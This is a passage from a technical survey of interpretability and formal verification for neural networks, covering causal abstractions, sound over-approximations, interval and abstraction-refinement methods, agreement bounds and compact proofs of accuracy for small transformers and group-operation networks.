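The simplest response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. Geiger and colleagues point out that linear maps have worked for many tasks in language models, and that a later layer can easily read information stored linearly. As of 2025, they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use non-linear codes, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position. Allowing only linear maps would miss those codes, and can still allow parasites.

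A second response is to require that the map work on new inputs. The map in the proof is essentially a lookup table, so there is no reason to expect it to work on inputs it was not built for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that the non-linear map failed on the Pythia models when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The same kind of map had scored almost perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ in a meaningful way. This test is less likely to expose a parasite, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects will probably do so for new nouns too.

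An untrained network gives a baseline for these scores. A score of 85% on a trained MLP means little if the same map reaches 80% on random weights. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, so its score didn't show what the model had learned. A linear map's score rose as the model got better at the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify counting it in favour of linear maps. An untrained baseline also does little against parasites if the direction that steers the output exists only because of training.

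Another option is to learn the description from the network instead of having the analyst propose it. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) assume that earlier neurons influence later ones through a small number of hidden factors. Their method learns which earlier neurons influence each factor and which later neurons it affects. The factors are the variables of the description.

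With no further assumptions, one could split or mix the factors without changing anything observable. Saulus and colleagues therefore require each factor to have anchors: at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one that receives input only from that factor. A neuron that feeds only one factor influences the same later neurons as that factor, while a neuron that feeds two influences both sets, so one can identify the factors by finding the smallest sets. Under this assumption, they proved that the pattern of connections is unique except for the order of the factors. One can still relabel a factor's values, as one can record a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

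The method was tested on five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The expected variables were divisibility by 2, by 3 and by 6. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned factors matched these variables with an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant variables such as divisibility by 7. The match was clearest for divisibility by 2 and weak for divisibility by 3 (0.32).

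This is a promising way to avoid testing only the hypotheses people happen to think of, but the choice of description then depends on the method's assumptions. The analyst has to supply the number of factors in advance, and nobody has shown that large networks have anchors. Saulus and colleagues also haven't yet tested whether changing the discovered factors changes a network's behaviour as predicted.

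The remaining response is to accept several descriptions. Some differences between them are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider descriptions in which each variable corresponds to its own block of activations. They prove that one can invertibly recode the activations within each block, and move them to new positions, without invalidating any such description. Any other invertible change invalidates at least one. For example, replacing $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_2$ mixes two blocks. Setting $x_1$ to 0 then means copying the value of $x_2$ into the new variable, which is no longer an intervention on one variable. Two analysts whose alignment maps differ only by a recoding within blocks therefore have no substantive disagreement.

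Other differences between descriptions are real but may not matter for a given purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the differences between the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. They suggest that if the goal is to predict or control a network, a description that makes this possible may be enough.

### When disagreement matters for safety

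For a claim about outputs, it matters more that a description is sound than that it is unique. A description is sound if it rules out only what the network never does. Two sound descriptions can't contradict each other about what the network might do. One might show that the bracket network never marks the end as legal after an odd number of symbols, and the other that it never allows a fifth open bracket. Both claims would be true, and the second description would add to the first even if the two had no variables in common. Similarly, readings A and B of the small XOR network are equally good for a claim about its answers, because both are right for every input.

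A description that merely fits a sample offers no such protection. Under one description, the bracket network marks the end as legal when the shares of "a" and "b" are equal. Under another, it does so when the shares differ by less than 0.01. The two descriptions make the same predictions for every string of up to 100 symbols. But after 101 symbols with one bracket still open, the shares differ by 1/102, or about 0.0098, so the network would mark the end as legal under the second description but not the first. The safety property about open brackets therefore holds only under the first description, and we can't determine which description is correct by testing shorter strings.

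Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem when a safety measure depends on the network's internals. If engineers tried to stop Llama from carrying the one by deleting the two dimensions that the alignment map had identified, the model would still add almost as well as before. An attempt to remove a dangerous ability could fail in the same way, even if the variable it targeted had passed an interchange test.

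## When a property of the description holds for the network

A description offers a way to prove something about a network without running it on every input, through an argument in three steps:

1. The description has the property.
2. The description stands in a relation $R$ to the network.
3. Therefore the network has the property.

Software can often establish the first step, for example by searching the states of an automaton. Whether the conclusion follows depends on $R$. Urban and Miné (2021) point out in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that when engineers check a hand-made model of a system, the result holds for the model and not for the original system.

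For claims that something never happens, the right relation is easy to state. Let $B(N)$ be the set of all pairs of an input in scope and the output the network gives for it. Let $B(D)$ be the pairs that the description allows, and $P$ the pairs that the property permits. Then

$$B(N) \subseteq B(D) \ \text{ and } \ B(D) \subseteq P \quad\Rightarrow\quad B(N) \subseteq P$$

The first condition is the exact form of a sound abstraction, also called an over-approximation because the description may allow behaviour that the network never shows.

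Interpretability research rarely produces descriptions of this kind. The bracket program gives exactly one legal set for each string, so it is sound only if it is right about every string. We could loosen it to allow either answer about the end marker whenever the shares of "a" and "b" differ by less than 0.01. The loosened program would cover both rival descriptions at the end of the last section. It would still rule out ending any string of up to 100 symbols with a bracket open, but it would leave longer strings undecided. Someone would first have to prove that the network stays within the loosened rule, which nobody has done.

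### Interval bounds on two neurons

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out a general theory of sound abstractions for computer programs. An analysis based on a sound abstraction runs the program on a summary of many values at once, and the summary at each step includes every possible result. The simplest summary is an interval, which records only a lower and an upper limit.

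Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, give a network small enough to analyse by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2$$

Suppose $x$ can be any number from −1 to 3.

| Quantity | Interval from the analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| $h_1$ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
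| $h_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $y$ | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 |

The upper limit for $y$ is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. This proves that the output never exceeds 5 for any input in the range. The analysis can't prove that the output never exceeds 4, although that is also true, because the intervals allow $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$ at the same time. In the network, at least one of the two is always zero. When an analysis reports a possible violation that no input causes, the report is a false alarm.

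Splitting the input range at zero removes the false alarm. From −1 to 0, $h_1$ is zero and $y$ is at most 2. From 0 to 3, $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is at most 3. The two results together prove that the output never exceeds 3.

Another remedy is to use summaries that also record how neurons relate to one another, which takes more computation. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran one such analysis, DeepPoly, on an image network with 13.6 million neurons. The earlier DeepPoly programs in their comparison could finish networks of at most about 968,000 neurons. Even when the analysis finishes, its bounds may be too loose to prove the property.

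In the example, "the output never exceeds 5" is true of both the intervals and the network, but "the output sometimes reaches 5" is true only of the intervals. The network's behaviours are a subset of those the intervals allow, so if the intervals allow no forbidden behaviour, the network has none. But a particular behaviour that the intervals allow may be one that the approximation added.

The second limitation is rarely serious, because a single run of the network can prove a "sometimes" claim. Some abstractions handle both kinds of claim. *Automatic Abstraction* describes a three-valued method in which the answers "true" and "false" both carry over to the system. The answer "unknown" means the engineer has to add detail.

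### Merging states and splitting them again

For machines with states, the standard method is existential abstraction. A function $h$ assigns each state to a group, and the groups become the states of a smaller machine. The smaller machine can move from group $\hat{s}$ to group $\hat{t}$ if at least one state in the first group has a transition to a state in the second:

$$\hat{s} \to \hat{t} \quad\text{if}\quad \exists\, s, t:\ h(s) = \hat{s},\ \ h(t) = \hat{t},\ \ s \to t$$

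Every run of the original machine then has a counterpart in the smaller one, so "never" claims carry over.

Take the six-state machine for brackets nested at most four deep, and merge depths one to four into a single state, "open".

| State | After "a" | After "b" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | reject |
| open | open or reject | 0 or open |
| reject | reject | reject |

The property to prove is again that the machine never accepts a string with an odd number of symbols. The smaller machine can accept the three-symbol string "a a b" by moving from 0 to open, staying in open, and returning to 0. The original machine is at depth one after reading "a a b" and doesn't accept it, so this is another false alarm.

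Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, use such false alarms to decide where the abstraction needs more detail. Their method finds the merged state at which the counterexample stops matching any real run, and splits it. After "a a" the original machine is at depth two, but only depth one leads back to 0 on "b", so these two depths must be in different groups. Splitting "open" into odd and even depths is enough. Every symbol that doesn't lead to the reject state now switches the machine between odd and even depths, so it can return to 0 only after an even number of symbols.

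The final abstraction has four states, and it would still have four if the original machine allowed brackets nested to any depth. Searching those four states can therefore prove the property even for a machine with infinitely many states.

Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that adds the least detail is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method, and they use a quicker approximate rule instead. With this rule, they checked a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 one-bit memory elements, which two other checkers had failed to handle, and found a subtle error after three rounds of refinement.

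### A smaller network that errs in one direction

Elboher and colleagues apply the same approach to neural networks. They replace a network $N$ with a smaller network $\bar{N}$ whose output is at least as high for every input. If $\bar{N}$ never exceeds a limit $c$, then $N$ never exceeds it:

$$N(x) \le \bar{N}(x) \le c$$

Merging neurons can achieve this. For example, suppose two inputs are never negative and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2)$. We can merge the two neurons by taking the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adding the outgoing weights, which gives $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 3x_2)$. This raises the output from 11 to 15 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and never lowers it for non-negative inputs. Other neurons lower the output when their value rises, so for those we take the smaller of each pair of incoming weights instead. Elboher and colleagues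 therefore sort neurons into four types, duplicating some where necessary, and merge only neurons of the same type.

If the smaller network is too coarse, the method splits some of the merged neurons again. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 for one input, the coarse version outputs 6, and the refined version outputs 1. For the claim that the output never exceeds 5, only the coarse version raises a false alarm on this input.

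Pruning a network down to a circuit also produces a smaller network, which often matches the original much more closely on typical inputs. But the circuit's output can be higher or lower than the original network's, so an upper limit on the circuit's output is not an upper limit on the network's. For a claim that the network never does something, the direction of the errors matters more than their average size.

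### What an agreement score can establish

Most descriptions of trained networks come with a score for how often they agree with the network on sampled inputs. Such a score supports a weaker conclusion. If the network violates a property on some input, then either the description also violates it there or the two give different outputs. Hence

$$P(\text{network violates}) \ \le\ P(\text{description violates}) + P(\text{they disagree})$$

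A proof about the description can reduce the first term on the right to zero, but it doesn't change the second. At 90% agreement, the threshold for a successful decompilation, the bound is 10% even if the program is proved to have the property. For the bracket program, the bound is 1%. Tightening the bound requires more information, because every disagreement might be a violation.

The bound is often no better than what we could learn by testing the network alone. When we measure agreement on a sample, we already have the network's outputs and can check each one for a violation. If the description never violates the property, every violation in the sample is also a disagreement, so counting violations gives an estimate at least as low as counting disagreements does. The proof about the description therefore adds nothing unless violations are harder to recognise than disagreements, or we establish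 agreement without sampling.

Rare failures barely affect the score. A failure on one input in a million lowers agreement by 0.0001 percentage points. A test with 10,000 random inputs would miss it 99% of the time, and a test would need about three million inputs to have a 95% chance of catching it. A system that answers 100 million questions a day would fail this way about 100 times a day.

### Why interventions do not close the gap

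Agreement under interventions is better evidence about a network's mechanism than agreement on outputs alone, but even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy covers only the inputs that supplied the activations. For example, the four-input network passes every swap between inputs of 0 and 1 but gives the wrong answer for (200, 0, 1, 0). Similarly, suppose a network has a special rule for one rare phrase, and the units that carry out the rule stay at zero when the phrase is absent. The network would pass every interchange test in which neither input contains the phrase.

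If a description were an exact causal abstraction of the network for every input in scope, its safety properties would also hold for the network. This would follow just from their outputs matching on all those inputs, so interventions aren't needed to establish it. Interventions can give a reason to expect the description to keep working on new inputs. They also suggest a way to divide a proof into parts, by showing that each component does its job for every value it could receive.

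### Axioms for the steps of a description

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) adapts abstract interpretation to descriptions of neural networks. It divides the network and the description into the same number of steps. After each step $i$, an abstraction function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations into the description's symbols, and a concretization function $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms must hold for at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs from a stated distribution.

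| Axiom | Requirement at each step $i$ |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Running the description from the input to step $i$ gives the symbols that $\alpha_i$ reads from the network. |
| Component equivalence | Given the symbols read from the network after the previous step, the description's step $i$ gives the right next symbols. |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing all the network's steps up to $i$ with the description's leaves the final output unchanged. |
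| Component replaceability | Replacing only step $i$ leaves the final output unchanged. |

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the steps together could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained to solve 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of two-part clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible choices. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

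In their account, the first layer gathers the two parts of each clause in one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula under various assignments of true and false to its variables, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them fires. They wrote two versions of the rules for these neurons. In the simple version, a neuron fires if the formula is true under any assignment on that neuron's list. The detailed version uses decision trees, which can also include assignments that make a neuron less likely to fire.

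The researchers counted mismatches on test formulas and calculated the highest mismatch rate consistent with the count at 95% confidence. These upper limits are the values of $\varepsilon$:

| Comparison with the network | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses read from the first layer | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Which of the 34 neurons fire | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

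The limit in the first row is above zero even though the researchers found no mismatch in about 80,000 formulas.

The decision trees predict the neurons much better than the simple rules do, but the simple rules predict the answer better. So the decision trees are the better choice for claims about the network's internal states, and the simple rules are better for claims about its answers.

The simple rules can never call an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, because a neuron's rule holds only if some choice makes the formula true. The disagreement bound then implies, with 95% confidence, that the network makes this mistake on at most 0.29% of formulas from the same distribution. The description explains how the network reaches its answers, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, because the network's test error rate, counting mistakes of every kind, was already 0.24%.

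The scores depend on the translation functions too. To turn the description's symbols back into activations, the researchers set each firing neuron to 2, although they counted any value above 0.5 as firing. Without this boost, the replacement changed 13.5% of answers under the simple rules and 24.9% under the decision trees. Redundant components can also hide a wrong description if researchers replace them one at a time, as backup attention heads hid the effect of ablation in GPT-2.

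One of their checks does cover every input. To confirm that the first layer gathers clauses correctly, they calculated a lower limit on how much attention goes to the right place. Let $m$ be the lowest score that the first part of a clause could receive in any formula, and $M_j$ the highest score that each other position $j$ could receive. The share of attention on the first part is then at least

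$$\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + \sum_j e^{M_j}}$$

For example, if $m$ were 5 and nine other positions could each score at most 0, the share would be at least 94% for every formula. This is a sound bound of the same type as the intervals above, but it covers only one step of the explanation.

In other interpretability work, "certified" can mean quite different things. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies how closely an extracted mechanism matches a network on concrete data, so its certificates don't cover other inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about attention from single inputs to neighbourhoods around them, but it estimates part of the error from samples and doubles the result as a safety margin. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit that closes quotation marks, in a modified network the size of GPT-2, for every input in a declared set, but that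 set contains only 1,280 prompts.

### The property has to be expressible

Besides being sound, the description needs a vocabulary that can express the property. For example, "the network never allows a bracket to close unless one is open" is easy to state for the bracket program: "b" is legal only if the share of "a" exceeds the share of "b".

A description can lose this ability when it merges states. In the three-state machine above, "open" covers depths one to four. Another "a" is legal at the first three depths but not the fourth, so the statement "another 'a' is legal" is neither true nor false of the merged state. Clarke and colleagues' theorem requires all states merged by the abstraction to agree on every elementary statement in the property.

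The property "the network never deceives anyone" is much harder to express. Whether an answer deceives someone depends on the facts, on what the listener comes to believe, and perhaps on what the system represents as true or is trying to achieve. A description made up of attention heads, symbol counts or machine states has no terms for most of these. Bollig discusses a simpler case, in which nobody can practically write down which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need a neural network for the task. He contrasts this with properties that people can formalise, such as robustness, which requires that small changes to an image don't completely change its classification.

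One option is to prove a substitute property. If a description had a variable for whether the model represents a statement as true, we could try to prove that the model never asserts a statement when that variable is false. The proof would depend on whether the variable is labeled correctly. A plausible label can pass an interchange test and still be wrong, as the carry variable in Llama showed. Even with the right label, the proof would not rule out misleading answers made up entirely of true statements.

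### Do simple accounts leave out the dangerous cases?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that simple explanations of large models are bound to miss what matters for safety. An advanced model's terabytes of weights would have to be reduced to perhaps a paragraph for a person to hold the explanation in mind. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers, so a short explanation leaves out those cases first, and risks often arise there. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder's finding that looking for explanations can lead people to overlook exceptions.

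Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide some evidence for this view. In five families of language models, they replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active learned features before and after. With one set of features for GPT-2, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, so only eight or nine of the 20 stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05. An auditor who relied on the features to spot dangerous requests could therefore miss a reworded one. Some of the instability comes from the model rather than the features, however, since swapping one word also changed the model's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

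The objection is strong against descriptions that only have a high agreement score, because such a description can still be wrong in every unusual case, but it is weaker against sound abstractions. The four-state bracket machine is far simpler than a machine with unlimited depth, yet it is enough to prove its property without exceptions. Because it merges cases instead of dropping them, its simplicity leads to false alarms but not missed violations. No one yet knows whether a large language model has a sound abstraction that is both small and precise enough to be useful.

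There is also a more general reply, which is that an account can limit the effect of what it doesn't explain. Write the network's output as the description's output plus a remainder, $N(x) = D(x) + r(x)$. If someone proves that the remainder never exceeds $\delta$ in size, then for every input in scope

$$D(x) \le c - \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad N(x) \le c$$

For instance, suppose a positive score means "legal", and a description of the bracket network gives the end marker a score of at most −2 whenever a bracket is open. If the remainder is never larger than 1.5, the network's score is at most −0.5, so the network never marks the end as legal while a bracket is open, whatever else the remainder does. If the remainder could be as large as 3, the network's score could be as high as 1, and the description would no longer rule out that mistake.

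Ladner and Althoff compute bounds of this kind for learned features. As in the certified circuit search, they use a verifier to bound the difference between the original and its substitute, in this case a layer of the model and its feature-based replacement. The bound holds across a region of activations around a sentence and its reworded versions. In an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier proved that the error in each coordinate was typically below 1, about as much as rewording changes the model's own activations. The bounds were much looser in later layers, where direct attacks confirmed that the actual errors were larger too.

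Training the replacement with verification in mind reduced the limit for one middle layer by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 after rewording. The researchers also analysed each layer separately, using a region built from activations recorded there. Calculating a limit for the whole model would require following every possible rewording from the input through all the layers, which current verifiers can't do for language models of that size.

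## Proofs built from explanations

Interval analysis covers every input, but its bounds are often too loose because it doesn't use how a particular network solves its task. An explanation describes how the network does this, but researchers usually test it only on samples. A compact proof uses an explanation to shorten the derivation of a bound that covers every input.

### Bounds that hold even if the explanation is wrong

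*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. It relies on a program called a verifier, which takes a network's weights and calculates a number that is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, supply the explanation as a separate input, which makes the requirement easy to state:

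$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for all weights } \theta \text{ and all explanations } E$$

A false explanation may lead to a low bound, but never to one above the true accuracy.

Two trivial verifiers meet this requirement. One always returns zero without doing any work, which proves nothing. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. An explanation is useful if it lets a verifier get close to the exact accuracy with much less computation than running every input.

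To keep the bound valid, the verifier replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would make the answer worst. A circuit search typically uses zeros or averages instead.

The complete proof consists of a mathematical argument that the verifier never overstates any network's accuracy, and a record of running the verifier on one set of weights. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that record. They treat the arithmetic as exact and leave rounding errors for later work.

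### The largest of four numbers

Their test case is a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and a width of 32, with no MLP and no layer normalisation. The $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

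The output depends on three paths through the network. One determines how much attention each number receives, another determines what the head adds to the output for each number it attends to, and the third runs directly from the last number to the output.

In all 151 networks, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 10, 20, 30, 25, then the 30 gets about 99.8% of the attention. If the other three numbers are all 29, the 30 gets only about 53%. Copying works for numbers above about 6, and smaller ones rarely matter because the largest number is below 7 in only about one input in 7,000. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

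Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. The table shows the average bound for some of them.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Split the network into its three paths | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Also use the rule that attention depends on size | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
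| Also replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern | 0.675 | $2^{22}$ |
| Simplify the direct path instead, with a crude limit on the error | 0.0000034 | $2^{21}$ |

The proof in the second row works because attention produces a weighted average. Take the input 10, 20, 30, 25. Gross and colleagues prove that the network answers this input correctly if it correctly answers every sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the input, such as 10, 10, 30, 25 or 20, 20, 30, 25. The verifier therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

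The proofs that need less computation also avoid checking every combination of three numbers by considering two at a time and assuming the worst about the third. This requires the rule about attention. When all the other numbers are well below the largest, they get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. The proof sets a minimum gap and counts any input with a smaller gap as a failure, even if the network would answer it correctly.

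### Combining worst cases

The drop from 0.702 to 0.349 comes entirely from how the verifier combines worst cases. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of $10y \pm 0.1$ and $-10y \pm 0.1$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The sum is always at least −0.2. But a verifier that minimizes each quantity separately will use $y = 0$ for the first and $y = 1$ for the second, and get −0.1 − 10.1 = −10.2. The better method moves the shared part, $10y$, from one quantity to the other before taking the minimum, so the large terms cancel and the result is −0.2.

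The bound in the last row of the table has a similar cause. It is 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A better limit on the error from the same simplification raises it to 0.633. Neither the network nor the explanation has changed, so a bound near zero may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation.

### How unexplained errors compound

Small errors are a more fundamental problem when the explanation gives no information about how they combine. Suppose 100 components each contribute an error of 0.01 to an answer's score, in either direction. The total error is typically about 0.1 if the signs are random, but it is 1 if they are all the same. When the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be correct, but a verifier that has to allow for the worst case can't prove it.

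Gross and colleagues found that the table of attention scores is very close to a single pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. That pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one, so replacing the table with it causes little error. The table is a product of several weight matrices, and the researchers also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying them. The actual errors stayed small, but the worst-case limit on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger, which made the accuracy bound useless.

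Avoiding this requires knowing why the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that this often has no short explanation a person could understand. If they are right, a better account of the main mechanism won't be enough by itself, because the looseness comes from what looks like noise.

### Three accounts of networks that combine permutations

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form the group $S_5$. The network takes two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and must output the permutation $x \star y$ that has the same effect as applying both. It has one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs.

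Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. In this account, the network converts $x$ and $y$ to matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The researchers did not explain how the hidden neurons carry out the multiplication.

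Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 for an account based on cosets, which are sets of permutations that share some feature, such as moving object 2 to place 4. A neuron might be inactive whenever the combined permutation has this feature. When active, it raises the scores of answers that lack the feature. This account leaves much of the network unspecified, because many different weights fit it, including some that would give poor answers.

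Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. The simplest case to picture has three objects, placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. Each of the six permutations is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can represent. Suppose a neuron's input from $x$ is how far along a fixed direction $a$ the permutation $x$ places one particular corner. This input is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as the representation account requires. It also has only three possible values, one for each corner, so the permutations that share a value form three pairs, which are the cosets.

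A full circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of corners $b$ and $b'$. Together, these neurons give a possible answer $z$ the score

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\, b'} b^{\top} \rho(x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b - b')\big]$$

where $\rho$ gives the matrix for a permutation. If $z$ is the right answer, the permutation in brackets leaves everything in place. Suppose the corners are at distance 1 from the origin, and $a$ is a vector of length about 1.15 for which $a^{\top} b$ is 1, 0 and −1 at the three corners. The right answer then scores 2, two of the wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1. The same six scores occur for every $x$ and $y$, so checking one pair of inputs is enough to check them all.

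For five objects, the corners become five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The group has another four-dimensional representation, but its smallest set of vectors has ten members, so a full circuit needs 100 neurons. This difference in size explains why networks learn the second representation less often, which was a puzzle in the earlier work.

### Turning the accounts into bounds

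The verifier for the new account works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

The real network must be right on every input counted in the last step. If the explanation is wrong, the limit in step 3 will be large and the count will be low.

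Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. They built a verifier from the coset account but not from the representation account, which treats the neurons' multiplication as a black box.

| Basis for the proof | Average accuracy proved | Networks with at least 95% proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | All | 2.20 s |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 45% | 0.75 s |
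| Cosets | 0% | None | Not reported |

The average of 50.4% is misleading because the bound was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the rest. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%.

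The networks for which the proofs failed still had the properties that both earlier accounts describe, so the failures revealed gaps that those accounts had missed. Interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with intervention experiments, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not fit the account, the results also favored it.

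### Choosing a description by what it proves

Compact proofs provide a way to compare descriptions at different levels by the accuracy they prove and the computation they need. Using the weights alone gives an exact answer but takes the most computation. A less detailed description takes less, but it proves a lower accuracy if it omits something that matters. In the $S_5$ networks, a description based on cosets leaves out too much about how the neurons work together, while one based on sets of vectors includes enough detail to prove high accuracy in about a third of the time the exact calculation takes.

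In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) find this approach promising because it assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. It also avoids unrestricted alignment maps, which can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. A contrived explanation helps only if it leads to a good bound with little computation.

The comparison is fair only between proofs of similar length. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs that reduce the attention scores to a single pattern, the bound was higher for networks whose scores were closer to such a pattern. But across all their strategies, proofs that used more of the explanation gave lower bounds, because they also left out more detail.

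A high bound is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters for accuracy, but a bound of zero is weak evidence against one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a verifier takes judgement, and that their coset verifier may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The coset result shows only that this version of the account proves nothing about accuracy. The networks could still have cosets, and the new account implies that they do.

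### An MLP that approximates an integral

Networks that do modular addition presented a similar gap. In the pizza type, the MLP has to double the angle of the vector it receives. Earlier researchers had confirmed this doubling by running all the inputs, without explaining how the neurons achieve it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons approximate an integral:

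$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right] \cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3} \cos \omega(a+b-c)$$

The right-hand side is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The network approximates the integral with 512 neurons, most of which respond mainly to one frequency. Each neuron has its own angle $\varphi_i$, and the corresponding angle in its output weights is almost exactly $2\varphi_i$, as the formula requires. The neurons act like the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. A neuron's angle determines the height of its rectangle, and its weights determine the width.

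This makes it possible to bound the error without running the network. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so at a distance $d$ from $\varphi_i$ the rectangle's height is wrong by at most $2d$. Adding up these errors over all the rectangles gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the modulus, while running the network on every pair of numbers takes time proportional to the number of neurons times the square of the modulus.

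For the four frequencies in their main network, Yip and colleagues proved upper limits of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error of the part of the MLP that does the doubling. The actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. A limit below 1 shows that the integral explains something, but these limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. One reason is that having too many rectangles in one region partly cancels having too few in the next, and the proof has no efficient way to account for this. The limits also cover only the MLP's output, so they don't prove that the network gives the right answers.

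The explanation holds for many of the networks but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Where these networks approximated the integral closely, the median limit was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a simple bound that doesn't use the explanation.

They also found why the outputs of these pizza networks resemble those of the clock algorithm. Most neurons have a weaker second frequency, twice the main one. It raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the case where the pizza method is weakest.

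### Longer inputs and larger models

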